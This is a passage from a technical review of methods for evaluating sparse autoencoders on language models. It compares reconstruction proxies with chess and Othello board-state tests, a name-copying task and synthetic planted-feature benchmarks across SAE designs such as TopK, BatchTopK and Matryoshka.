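Brzozowski and Chung used similar evidence to support aligned training, their constraint on encoder and decoder weights. They trained L1 SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and four sparsity penalties. They report that aligned training improved explained variance and loss recovered across the whole frontier, again measuring loss recovered against a zeroed-activation baseline. The gains held when they increased training from 50 million to 500 million tokens. They also show improvements for TopK and BatchTopK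 SAEs at the less sparse settings.

Their case that alignment improves the latents themselves is weaker. In ordinary SAEs, latents whose encoder and decoder weights have a higher inner product tend to have higher automated interpretability scores. But the correlation is 0.32, so alignment accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in scores.

Brzozowski and Chung call reconstruction a proxy and add a test from SAEBench. A classifier learns to predict a person's profession from the SAE's latents, using data in which profession is linked to gender. The researcher then switches off the latents that carry gender and checks the classifier on balanced data. Aligned training did better at every sparsity level on Pythia. On Gemma, ordinary training was slightly ahead up to an L0 of about 110, which is half of the usual range, and aligned training was ahead above that. Brzozowski and Chung conclude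 that alignment helps more as the SAE becomes more selective, but the trend on Gemma was the opposite, because a higher L0 means a less selective SAE.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, ask a narrower question: when does a model running on SAE reconstructions behave enough like the original to support a guarantee about it? They first record which latents fire on a set of calibration texts. Apart from a margin for sampling error, their guarantee is

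loss of original ≤ loss with SAE + average loss gap + Δη

The first term on the right is the model's loss with the SAE inserted and only the recorded latents available. The second is the average absolute difference in loss between the original model and the model with the full SAE. In the third, η is the share of new texts that need a latent outside the recorded set, and Δ is the largest difference in loss that their scoring allows. They count the guarantee as informative if the right-hand side is below the loss from assigning equal probability to every token in the vocabulary, which is about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B.

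For an SAE at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the bound with 10,000 evaluation texts was 7.9 bits, compared with the model's own loss of about 5.3. At layers 4, 8, 12 and 16, the measured terms alone totaled 17.05 to 26.3 bits, so more text could not make the bound informative. Errors were larger at early layers, and later layers amplified them. In GPT-2 small, the results differed much less between layers. The test itself may also worsen the results, because it keeps a fixed number of each SAE's largest activations even if the SAE was trained with another rule.

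An SAE can pass the test without closely preserving the model's predictions. The SAE at layer 20 passes, given enough text, although the model with it inserted agrees with the original on the most likely next token only 36% of the time. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also say that their guarantee concerns predictions and does not address whether individual latents are interpretable.

### The case for reconstruction measures

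L0 and explained variance take little compute because they need only stored activations and a trained SAE. Loss recovered also requires running the language model, but none of the three needs labels or human judgement.

Reconstruction measurements can be very precise. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained three gated SAEs with the same settings at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, and inserting them into the model gave cross-entropies between 2.778 and 2.793. The baseline with a similar L0 gave 3.028, so the gap between designs was about 15 times the spread between repeats. The human study of the same designs collected 342 ratings but did not settle whether one was more interpretable than the other.

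The strongest argument for measuring reconstruction is that an SAE that reconstructs poorly leaves out part of the model. When Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal inserted an SAE at layer 4 of Llama-3-8B, the model's top prediction matched the original's less than 1% of the time. An explanation built from that SAE's latents omits most of what the model needs to make its predictions, however clear the latents look.

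That argument justifies rejecting an SAE that reconstructs very poorly. It gives less support for ranking the rest by their reconstruction curves, because in the toy models a dictionary of feature mixtures reconstructed better than the true features when L0 was too low.

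## Tests on models whose internal variables are known

Reconstruction curves and interpretability ratings can't distinguish real features from efficient mixtures of them. Board games allow a more direct check because the rules determine the board position after every move. Karvonen and colleagues trained and released more than 500 SAEs for a chess model and more than 500 for an Othello model.

The two language models have the same architecture, with 8 layers and activation vectors of 512 entries. The Othello model learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and the chess model from 16 million games between people on the website Lichess. The SAEs have 4,096 or 8,192 latents and reconstruct the residual stream after the sixth layer. The four kinds of SAE are ordinary L1, p-annealed, gated, and gated with annealing.

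### Why the board is a credible reference

The board position can serve as ground truth only if the model represents it. To check this, Karvonen and colleagues trained linear probes on the same activations. The probes recovered the position with an F1 of 0.98 in chess and 0.99 in Othello. A probe on a chess model with random weights scored only 0.26, so the high scores depend on what the model learned rather than on the probe working out the position from the moves.

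The Othello model also appears to use this information. In 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg altered its activations along the directions their probes had found, and its predicted moves changed to match the altered board.

Linear probes succeed when pieces are labelled "mine" and "yours" but fail when they are labelled "white" and "black", because the models represent the board from the point of view of the player to move. The test therefore uses only activations from just before white moves, so that "mine" always means white. In a chess transcript such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", these are the activations at the full stop after each move number.

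The scoring also excludes pieces on their starting squares. Early in a game most pieces haven't moved, so a latent that only tracks how far the game has progressed can predict where many of them are. An SAE on the chess model's first layer, which holds very little information about the board, scored 0.52 on board reconstruction when starting squares counted and 0.01 when they didn't.

The main list of properties contains the 768 facts about pieces on squares for chess and 128 similar ones for Othello. Karvonen and colleagues also drew up a list of strategic properties for chess from their knowledge of the game and earlier research on the chess program AlphaZero. It has 12 single facts, such as whether the player to move is in check, and two sets of 64, one for the squares the opponent threatens and one for the squares the player can legally move to. Othello has no such list because its model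 learned from random play.

The strategic list is a less reliable ground truth because probes scored below 0.95 on 6 of its 14 concepts, including 0.67 for pins (a piece that can't move without exposing its king) and 0.68 for forks (an attack on several pieces at once). An SAE may lack a latent for pins because the model has no linear feature for them.

### Coverage and board reconstruction

Both scores start by turning each latent into a yes-or-no detector. Latent i counts as on when

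zᵢ > t × (largest activation of latent i)

where t is a threshold between 0 and 0.9. Coverage then finds the best single detector for each property and averages the results:

coverage = (1/|G|) × Σ_g max over i and t of F1(latent i at threshold t, property g)

Here G is the list of properties and |G| is its length. A score of 1 means every property has a latent that detects it perfectly. Because t is a fraction of the latent's maximum, multiplying all of a latent's activations by a constant leaves coverage unchanged. Correcting shrinkage that way therefore can't raise the score.

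Board reconstruction asks whether the latents can recover the position together:

1. On 1,000 games, label each latent with every property that it predicts with a precision of at least 0.95.
2. On 1,000 other games, predict that a property holds whenever at least one latent with that label is on.
3. Compute the F1 of the predicted board against the real one at each position, and average over positions.

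Suppose a latent fires on 80 positions, 76 of which have a knight on f3, and the sample contains 200 positions with a knight there. Its precision is 76/80 = 0.95 and its recall is 76/200 = 0.38, so its F1 is

2 × 0.95 × 0.38 / (0.95 + 0.38) ≈ 0.54

The latent just qualifies for the label "knight on f3" in board reconstruction, and its low recall doesn't affect whether it qualifies. The coverage score for this property is 0.54 if no other latent scores higher.

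A second latent might also fire on 80 positions, 76 of them with a knight on f3, but never on the same positions as the first. Together the two would detect 152 of the 200 knights at the same precision, for an F1 of 0.84. Coverage would stay at 0.54 because it is computed from only the best single latent.

In chess, many latents detect a configuration, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. Such a latent is precise about each piece but misses most of the positions that contain it. When reconstruction is high but coverage is low, the dictionary contains the information but splits it among latents that detect combinations.

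The precision rule is also a hard cutoff. If the first latent had been right on 75 positions instead of 76, its precision would be 0.94 and it would add nothing to the reconstruction for this property, while its F1 would barely change. A small difference in training could therefore change the reconstruction score more than it changes coverage.

### How much of the board the SAEs recovered

The table shows the best scores that Karvonen and colleagues obtained on board positions.

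| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The SAEs captured something that the models had learned. Although the SAEs were trained without labels, their latents recover the Othello board almost as well as probes trained with labels. On coverage, however, the best of hundreds of SAEs scored only about half as high as the probe.

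Another table in the same paper gives different best scores for chess, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Since two figures for the same quantity differ by 0.18, small gaps between designs are weak evidence that one is better than another.

The Othello coverage score may instead be too low. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reused the scoring suite and points out that it divides by 192 properties (three states for each square) but scores only 128, because it ignores empty squares. No SAE can therefore exceed 0.667. If the published 0.52 was calculated this way, the average over the 128 scored properties is 0.78, and SAEs match single squares far better in Othello than in chess. The gap between probe and SAE would also be smaller than the table suggests, because the probe's 0.99 is above the cap and can't be on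 the same scale.

The strategic properties show how uneven the results are:

| Property | Linear probe | SAE reconstruction | SAE coverage | SAE coverage, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| En passant capture available | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Player has a queen | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Player can give check | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
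| Fork | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Pin | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The en passant result is the most impressive in the table. This pawn capture is legal only immediately after an opposing pawn has advanced two squares and landed beside the player's own, so detecting it requires information about both the last move and the position. The perfect score for check is less impressive, because chess notation marks a check with a plus sign and a latent could just detect that character.

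The coverage of 0.54 for "can give check" means very little, because an SAE on a random-weight model reached 0.52. Even an uninformative latent can score well on a common property. A latent that fires on every position has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the property's frequency p, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). If the property held in 35% of positions, this latent would score 0.52.

### Where the board scores and the proxies disagree

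Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents performed equally well on the proxy metrics, but the wider ones had better results on both board scores. They had expected the wider SAEs to be better because of their greater capacity, so they take this as a sign that the new metrics measure differences in quality that the proxies don't.

That may be right, but the new metrics also favour wider dictionaries by design. Coverage uses the best latent for each property, so adding latents cannot lower it if the existing ones stay the same. Extra latents also make it more likely that the dictionary contains precise detectors for board reconstruction. Some of the improvement could therefore come from having more latents to choose from.

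The comparison between p-annealed and gated SAEs avoids this problem because it can hold width fixed. Karvonen and colleagues contradict themselves about the result. They first say that p-annealed SAEs perform on par with gated ones on both the old and new metrics, but later say that the two are similar on the proxies while p-annealing shows "clear improvements" on the new metrics. The later statement makes sense only as a comparison with gated SAEs, because it appears in a passage about differences that proxies hide. If it were a comparison with L1 SAEs, there would be no contradiction.

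The findings they state for particular measures are narrower:

| Measure | p-annealed against L1 | p-annealed against gated |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the chess board | Better | Comparable |
| Coverage of the Othello board | Better | Comparable |
| Board reconstruction | Better overall, not broken down by game | No separate finding |
| Strategic properties in chess | No separate finding | No separate finding |
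| Loss recovered in chess | Better | Gated ahead |

The evidence consists of scatter plots in which each point is one SAE with its own settings, and no table gives scores by training method. The plots support the claim that p-annealing improves on the L1 baseline and roughly matches gated SAEs on coverage in both games, but they don't establish that it beats gated SAEs on either new metric. In its conclusion, the paper claims only an improvement over the standard SAE.

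The loss-recovered result matters more for whether proxies can rank variants. In chess, the gated SAEs preserved more of the model's performance than the p-annealed ones, but their latents matched pieces on squares no better, as measured by coverage. Someone choosing by loss recovered would therefore pick the gated design.

Both board scores were highest for SAEs near the bend in the sparsity-fidelity frontier, beyond which more active latents add little fidelity. So the proxies seem useful for finding a reasonable L0, even though they are a poor guide to which of two good designs has the better latents.

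### What later users of the test found

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* repeats the chess test with Matryoshka, L1, p-annealed, gated and TopK SAEs. Bussmann and colleagues found no significant difference between them on either score. Each design tended to do best at an L0 below 150, and their best scores were fairly similar. This casts some doubt on the advantage of p-annealing over L1, although two designs with equal best scores can still differ at a given L0.

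It is a little surprising that Matryoshka SAEs do not lead, since absorption lowers a latent's recall and coverage should reflect that. They may not lead because pieces on squares form a flat list. A knight on f3 is not a special case of another property on the list, so there is no parent latent for nesting to protect. If so, the chess test largely fails to measure the fault that this design targets, and its results provide little evidence of how the design ranks on language models.

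The Matryoshka SAEs got worse above an L0 of 150. Bussmann and colleagues suggest this is because 150 active latents is a lot for activations with only 512 dimensions.

On Othello, Cao and colleagues did find large differences. They compared eight designs at similar sparsity, with L0s between 184 and 260, using five of the released SAEs and three they trained themselves. Two of the eight are less common designs that compare an activation with stored prototypes. Board reconstruction ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. For each design, they used the SAE with L0 closest to 219, so the spread may partly reflect how poorly each design performs at an L0 that doesn't suit it. This may help explain the contrast with chess.

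Cao and colleagues then used the SAEs to detect illegal moves without labels. They inserted an illegal move into a recorded game and measured how much the activations changed from one move to the next, compared with the usual change at that stage of a legal game. They scored the detector by the probability that it ranks a random illegal move above a random legal one, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.68 on the raw activations and about 0.75 on the latents of a gated SAE, the best of the eight. A linear probe trained on labelled moves scored 0.94.

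This result is only weak evidence for gating, because it comes from one SAE per design, and five of the SAEs received raw activations while the other three received standardised ones. A design can also make jumps between moves easier to see without having latents that match the board better.

The released Othello games are also unbalanced. Cao and colleagues found that the file had been sorted alphabetically and cut off at 45 megabytes, which left one of the four equivalent opening moves with 11% of the games instead of 25%. This can distort averages over squares, but it should matter less for comparisons between SAEs, because they all use the same games.

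*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025), which is not an SAE paper, also uses the same 768 chess properties and the coverage formula.

### A language task with a known mechanism

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) gets a reference for ordinary text from a narrow task that earlier researchers had traced through GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues (2023) had shown that some attention heads detect the repeated name and its position, and others then copy the remaining name.

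Three attributes describe each prompt: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and which of them appears first. Makelov and colleagues built a supervised dictionary with one direction for each value of each attribute. The direction for "the next name is Mary" is

u_Mary = (average activation over prompts where the next name is Mary) − (average activation over all prompts)

An activation should then be close to the overall average plus three such directions. To change the model's answer from Mary to Anna, one subtracts u_Mary from the activation and adds u_Anna.

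This dictionary was tested before it was used as a standard. For edits to the next name or the order of names, swapping one direction gave the same prediction as inserting the real activation from the altered prompt more than 80% of the time. Edits to the repeated name were harder to judge because the predictions often matched even without an edit.

They then trained L1 SAEs at each point in the mechanism, some on task prompts and others on general web text, and compared them with the supervised dictionary in three ways.

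The simplest test replaced the activations with reconstructions and measured how well the model did the task. The task-trained SAEs were significantly worse than the supervised dictionary, and the SAEs trained on web text were even worse.

For the editing test, an algorithm looked for the few latents whose removal or addition would bring the activation closest to that of the altered prompt. It could choose different latents for every prompt, whether or not anyone could interpret them. With up to six changes, the task-trained SAEs could edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the next name. The SAEs trained on web text often needed 32 or more changes for a measurable effect.

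As a baseline, Makelov and colleagues also trained SAEs on the task with decoder directions frozen at their random starting values. These did much worse than ordinary task-trained SAEs, so learning the directions helped. But they controlled this behaviour about as well as general-purpose SAEs trained on web text.

The interpretability results were better. Both kinds of SAE had many latents that matched combinations of the attributes with high F1 scores. Keeping only the well-matched latents of the task-trained SAEs often preserved much of the model's performance.

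Makelov and colleagues describe a failure, which they call feature occlusion, that would not show up in a reconstruction score. At a head that copies names, the activation contains both the next name and the repeated name, and removing either changes the model's preference between them by about the same amount. Yet SAEs with a wide range of widths and penalties learned latents for individual next names and few for repeated ones. Makelov and colleagues suspect this happens because the next name has a slightly larger magnitude in the activation. Squared error rewards an SAE for capturing large components, whatever their effect on the model's output.

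The study can't be used to rank variants, because it tested only the L1 design and its SAEs had little tuning. Karvonen and colleagues add that the approach doesn't scale, because it requires a detailed understanding of how the model performs the task.

### Did the researchers choose the right properties?

People wrote the list of properties for each of these tests, and the model's own variables may differ from them. One latent in the chess model fires for a knight on e2 when black is to move and for a knight on e7 when white is to move. These are two properties if described by square, but for the player about to move, both are an opposing knight one square in front of its own back rank. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* reports that SAEs on the Othello model also reveal tile stability (whether a disc is safe from being flipped), which neither board score includes.

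High probe scores address only part of the objection. They show that the model's activations contain the information, but a probe adds up evidence from the whole vector. It could detect "knight on f3" from one direction for that fact or from a dozen directions for configurations that include it. In the second case, an SAE that found the model's features exactly would have low coverage. The chess score of 0.48 could therefore be due to poor latents or to a list of facts that doesn't match the model's features, and we can't determine which from coverage alone.

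In the master's thesis *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026; not the author of *HiPACE*) looked for a rule to match each latent, rather than a latent to match each property. Zhang trained a small model on a 6×6 version of Othello and JumpReLU SAEs on each of its six layers. For every latent with enough data, Zhang then fitted a decision tree to predict when the latent fires from about 700 yes-or-no facts about the position and the moves so far.

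In the first layer, 35.8% of the latents had a rule with an F1 above 0.99, and many of the rules were very simple, such as "nobody has played on square 8 yet". The share fell with every layer, to 6.8% in the last. The accuracy of linear probes for the board rose from 79.0% in the first layer to 98.0% in the fifth, where only 10.2% of latents had such a rule. An activation can therefore contain a nearly complete board even when few latents correspond to simple facts about the game.

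Poor training is unlikely to explain this, because inserting an SAE changed the model's accuracy at finding legal moves by no more than 0.33 percentage points. To test whether the latents affect the model's moves, Zhang also switched off ten fifth-layer latents linked to an opposing disc on one square. The probability of moves that would be legal only without that disc rose from 20.0% to 34.1%, compared with 20.4% when an unrelated latent was switched off. These are case studies from a single game, though.

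About 20% of the SAE latents had no rule with an F1 above 0.9, even when Zhang replaced the single tree with a forest of 100. Zhang concludes that the list of facts is the limiting factor. That is plausible, but both methods could also fail on a latent that mixes several features in varying amounts. The 20% figure also underestimates how many latents people fail to understand, since some of the successful trees are ten levels deep and hardly count as explanations.

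Zhang used JumpReLU because TopK's fixed number of active latents severely harmed interpretability in early trials, but the thesis gives no scores for this comparison.

The objection affects rankings less than absolute scores, because every variant is scored against the same list. It still matters if one variant tends to learn latents for configurations and another tends to learn latents for single pieces. Low L0 and large width both encourage combined latents, so the safest comparisons hold both fixed.

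Makelov and colleagues accept that their attributes could miss a useful dictionary that divides the task in another way. But they argue that people will want to understand and change these attributes, so a dictionary that makes this difficult has a shortcoming. In their editing test, an SAE also gets credit for any small set of latents that produces the right change, whether or not a latent matches an attribute. The SAEs still did much worse than the supervised dictionary, so a mismatch between human concepts and latents can't fully explain their low scores.

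## Synthetic data with planted features

A low score on the board-game tests could come from a mismatched list of facts instead of poor latents. Synthetic data avoid this ambiguity because the researcher creates the features before training an SAE on their combinations.

The researcher can also change one property of the data, such as how often features occur together, while keeping the rest fixed. The toy-model experiments that revealed absorption and the harm of a wrong L0 used this approach, but their data had at most 50 features. The synthetic datasets in three studies from 2026 have between 256 and 16,384.

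### How SynthSAEBench generates its data

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso build each artificial activation in four steps:

1. Decide which features fire. The program draws a random number for each feature from a bell curve and switches the feature on if the number exceeds a threshold. The threshold sets how often the feature fires, and correlations between the random numbers make some features tend to fire together.
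2. Apply the hierarchy. A child feature stays on only if its parent is on. If several children of one parent are on, the program keeps one at random, since an animal can't be both a dog and a bird.
3. Give each remaining feature a strength. The average runs from 5 for the most frequent features to 4 for the rarest, and a child's strength rises and falls with its parent's.
4. Multiply each feature's direction by its strength and add up the results, plus a small constant vector.

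The second step would make child features rarer than intended, so the program makes them more likely to fire in the first step. If a parent should fire on 10% of samples and its child on 2%, the child starts with a 20% chance of firing, plus a correction for competition between siblings.

The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. As with words in a language, a few features are common and most are rare, with frequencies from 40% of samples down to 1 in 2,000. The hierarchy covers 10,880 features in 128 trees, each with one root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. Each sample contains 34 features on average, which is the true L0.

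The program starts with random feature directions and adjusts them slightly to reduce their overlap. The absolute cosine between a feature and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

They recommend SAEs with only 4,096 latents because they expect SAEs on language models to have fewer latents than the model has features. An average sample contains 34 features, about 25 of which are among the 4,096 most frequent, so 25 is a natural L0 for these SAEs. Training on 200 million samples takes 15 to 20 minutes on one GPU, so they could repeat every setting with five random seeds.

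### Measures of recovery

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) compares directions. An algorithm pairs latents with features one to one, choosing the pairs that make the total absolute cosine as high as possible. MCC is the average over those pairs:

MCC = (1 / number of pairs) × Σ |w · d|

Here w is the latent's decoder direction and d is the direction of the feature in the same pair, both of length 1.

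Uniqueness checks for duplicates. For each latent, the program finds the feature with the most similar direction, and several latents may have the same one:

uniqueness = number of different features found / number of latents

Finally, the benchmark treats each latent as a detector for its most similar feature, calculates its F1 over many samples, and averages over latents.

Suppose there are three perpendicular features, A, B and C. Two latents match A and the third matches B. All three detect their features perfectly, so the average F1 is 1. Uniqueness is 2/3. MCC has to pair one of the two duplicates with C, where the cosine is 0, so the MCC score is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67.

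With 4,096 latents and 16,384 features, MCC averages over 4,096 pairs and leaves out the other 12,288 features. Its realistic range is also narrower than 0 to 1. At the low end, a random direction already has an absolute cosine of about 0.15 with the nearest feature. At the high end, Chanin (2026) trained a decoder of this width on the true feature activations in *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, and its MCC was only about 0.87, probably because narrow dictionaries hedge.

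### Scores by architecture

The benchmark's published results cover five designs, but not plain TopK. The first four columns of scores are for an L0 of 25.

| Design | F1 | MCC | Uniqueness | Explained variance | F1 at L0 = 20 | MCC at L0 = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.879 | 0.793 | 0.999 | 0.779 | 0.860 | 0.746 |
| BatchTopK | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.984 | 0.792 | 0.818 | 0.753 |
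| JumpReLU | 0.732 | 0.753 | 0.989 | 0.795 | 0.824 | 0.743 |
| L1 | 0.556 | 0.604 | 0.898 | 0.765 | 0.578 | 0.583 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.446 | 0.693 | 0.828 | 0.835 | 0.444 | 0.675 |

At an L0 of 25, Matryoshka SAEs have the best latents by all three measures, even though they explain less variance than every other design except L1. Matching Pursuit SAEs explain the most variance but have the lowest F1, so someone choosing by explained variance would pick the design whose latents are the worst detectors. Ranking by explained variance does correctly place L1 below BatchTopK and JumpReLU.

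The differences are far larger than the variation between seeds, which is at most 0.003 for MCC, but not larger than the effect of L0. Lowering L0 from 25 to 20 raises BatchTopK's F1 by 0.087, about twice Matryoshka's remaining lead. BatchTopK is then slightly ahead on MCC. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute Matryoshka's decline at low L0 to dead latents rather than the design itself. They also improved Matryoshka's scores by giving each nested level its own loss term for reviving dead latents, so part of its lead depends on a training recipe that the original design lacked.

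Higher L0 increases recall and reduces precision in all designs, which is one reason no single L0 gives a fair comparison. An SAE may do best at an L0 below the true L0 because absorption keeps some parent latents inactive, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report two settings.

### Why Matching Pursuit reconstructs well with poor latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536, while keeping the number of features at 16,384, to find out where Matching Pursuit SAEs get their advantage. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap between features. As overlap increased, the other designs explained less variance, as one would expect, but Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more while their MCC and F1 fell.

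They attribute this to accidental overlap between directions. In a crowded space, the search can always find some direction that fits what remains of the activation, whether or not that direction's feature is present. The earlier example, in which an equal mix of two features activated a third latent, shows the same fault in two dimensions.

The low F1 may be partly due to how Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran the search. They used the same number of steps for every sample, even those with only a few features, and each surplus step can add a false positive. They left out the stopping rule that Costa and colleagues had used because earlier tests had not shown a benefit. Such a rule might improve precision, but it would not explain why explained variance increases with overlap.

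Later work on the same benchmark supports their account. Chanin had Claude, Anthropic's language model, repeatedly modify an SAE and rerun the test. In one successful change, the encoder selects latents, compares the unexplained part of the activation with its patterns, adjusts the pre-activations by 0.3 times the result, and selects again. One correction helped, but more than three gave higher explained variance and latents that no longer tracked the features well.

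This work also closed a gap that the original paper had treated as a limitation of SAEs. Logistic regression probes, trained with labels, detected the 4,096 most frequent features with an average F1 of 0.974, against 0.88 for the best SAE. Claude's changes, some of them suggested by Chanin, raised the SAE's F1 to 0.97 and its MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. Another researcher reported an F1 of 0.989 after discarding about a third of the active latents, which contributed little to the reconstruction. Much of the original gap seems to have come from unnecessary weak activations. The comparison had favoured the probes because they had a tuned threshold for each feature, while an SAE latent counted as firing at any value above 0.

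### A test that TopK passes and three designs fail

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used simpler data with more features per dimension. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made the features fire independently, with an average of about 20 present per sample. Their SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so both the width and the sparsity matched the data. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with the closest latent was above 0.8.

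In one version of the synthetic data, every feature fired on 0.625% of samples. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK recovered only 3, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them.

An explained variance of 0.67 is less impressive here than it sounds, because a dictionary this large can reconstruct well by choosing different directions for each input, even if none of them is correct. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the best match for a given activation has a cosine of roughly 0.32, so it captures about a tenth of the squared length. Repeating the search 20 times, each time matching what is left over, would leave only about an eighth unexplained.

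In the other version, frequencies varied from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost entirely the most frequent ones. Two SAEs with the same width, L0 and explained variance can therefore differ about fivefold in how many features they recover.

These percentages give every feature equal weight, whether it fires on one sample in sixteen or almost never. Under this distribution, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, and the most frequent 43% account for nearly 99%. If each SAE recovered the features in order of frequency, TopK found the features behind nearly all the firings in an average input, while the others missed those behind almost half.

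Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. That may be right, but the number of features present in their data varies from sample to sample, typically by four or five in either direction. Unlike TopK, BatchTopK allows for this variation, so one could equally have predicted the opposite result.

BatchTopK also recovered every feature in the 50-feature toy model when its L0 was correct. The main difference from the 3,200-feature data is probably crowding. In the 3,200-feature data, the interference in a latent's match with the activation has a standard deviation of nearly half a typical feature's strength. Even if a one-pass encoder used the true feature directions, more than 50 absent features would match the activation better than a typical present one. In SynthSAEBench, by the same rough calculation, the interference is about a fifth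 of a feature's strength. Crowding can explain why recovery is difficult, but it doesn't explain why TopK succeeds.

### The disagreement over TopK and Matryoshka

Korznikov and colleagues also trained the four designs on SynthSAEBench. Their recovery score is the mean of the highest cosine similarity between true and learned features. The last two columns show the benchmark's published results for comparison.

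| Design | Recovery, k = 20 | Recovery, k = 100 | Explained variance, k = 20 | Published MCC, L0 = 20 | Published explained variance, L0 = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 | 0.897 | Not tested | Not tested |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 | 0.844 | 0.743 | 0.791 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 | 0.799 | 0.753 | 0.789 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 | 0.773 | 0.746 | 0.770 |

On the same data at an L0 of 25, one study ranks Matryoshka first and the other ranks it last. BatchTopK scores 0.75 in one and 0.32 in the other, though its explained variance is almost the same in both.

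The recovery measures could account for much of the difference in level. MCC covers only as many features as there are latents. In their first experiment, Korznikov and colleagues scored every true feature, and if they did so here, all 16,384 count. Consider a published BatchTopK SAE with 4,096 latents and an MCC of 0.753. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), an audit that uses this benchmark to check other metrics, assumes that such SAEs learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent features. The remaining 12,288 would have cosines of about 0.13 with their closest latents, by chance alone. The average over all features is then

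(4,096 × 0.753 + 12,288 × 0.13) / 16,384 ≈ 0.29

This is close to the 0.32 that Korznikov and colleagues found. A score of about 0.3 could therefore come from an SAE that has learned a quarter of the features fairly well, rather than all of them badly.

Width probably differs too. Korznikov and colleagues say they kept the hyperparameters of their first experiment, where the width equalled the number of features, but they don't give a width for this one. If their score covers all 16,384 features, TopK would need at least about 10,000 latents to score 0.825. With only 4,096, each latent would have to match four nearly perpendicular features, and its average cosine with them couldn't be much above 0.5. TopK also explained more variance at k = 20 than any of the published SAEs in the table above, which again suggests a wider dictionary.

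An SAE with 4,096 latents succeeds if it represents frequent features without mixing in the rest, while one with 16,384 also has to find the rare features. Matryoshka training puts extra weight on the early latents, which should help with representing frequent features but may make rare ones harder to find. The two rankings could therefore both be correct, each for the task at its own width.

The choice of L0 also affects the comparison. The published results cover L0s from 15 to 45, so they include no comparison at k = 100, where Matryoshka falls furthest behind. At 20, the only setting the studies share, BatchTopK is slightly ahead of Matryoshka in both. The direct disagreement between the studies about these two designs is therefore smaller than the headline results suggest.

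Training also differed, in ways that are harder to assess. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used 200 million samples, their improved loss term for dead latents in Matryoshka SAEs, and JumpReLU settings tuned for synthetic data. Korznikov and colleagues don't state the number of samples or the share of dead latents for their synthetic SAEs. If many of their latents were dead or barely trained, a wide BatchTopK or Matryoshka SAE would behave like a narrow one and learn only frequent features. The rise in every design's score at k = 100 fits this explanation, since more latents are then active in each reconstruction and receive training signal. But if the score averages over latents rather than features, the calculation above doesn't apply, and BatchTopK's 0.32 remains unexplained.

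None of these differences explains the gap between TopK and BatchTopK within the study by Korznikov and colleagues. The study used the same data, target sparsity and recovery measure for both, yet TopK scored twice as high as BatchTopK at k = 20. Running plain TopK at the benchmark's standard settings would take about 20 minutes and would show whether its lead depends on width.

Korznikov and colleagues don't recommend TopK on this evidence. On a language model, they found that TopK SAEs with partly random weights stayed competitive with fully trained ones, and they conclude that TopK's advantage on synthetic data is an artefact of the simplified setup. That seems too strong, because TopK kept its lead on SynthSAEBench, which has the correlations and hierarchy their own data lacked, and the language-model test doesn't measure how many true features an SAE recovers.

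### Near-perfect reconstruction without recovery

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested plain L1 SAEs on 256 features in 64 dimensions. About 8 features are present at a time, or fewer when the data include child features, which fire only with their parents. The experiment follows a protocol from a published list of open problems for determining when an SAE recovers the true features and when it merges a child with its parent.

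Plascencia trained 200 SAEs, 20 for each of ten combinations of width, penalty and share of nested features. Recovery required each of the 256 features to have its own latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 between the two. None of the SAEs met this standard, and none contained a latent that met the definition of a merged pair. Their reconstruction errors were at most about 0.1% of the activations' squared length. Yet even in the best combination, only 3.6% of the features had a matching latent on average. The typical feature's cosine similarity to its closest latent was between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the combination.

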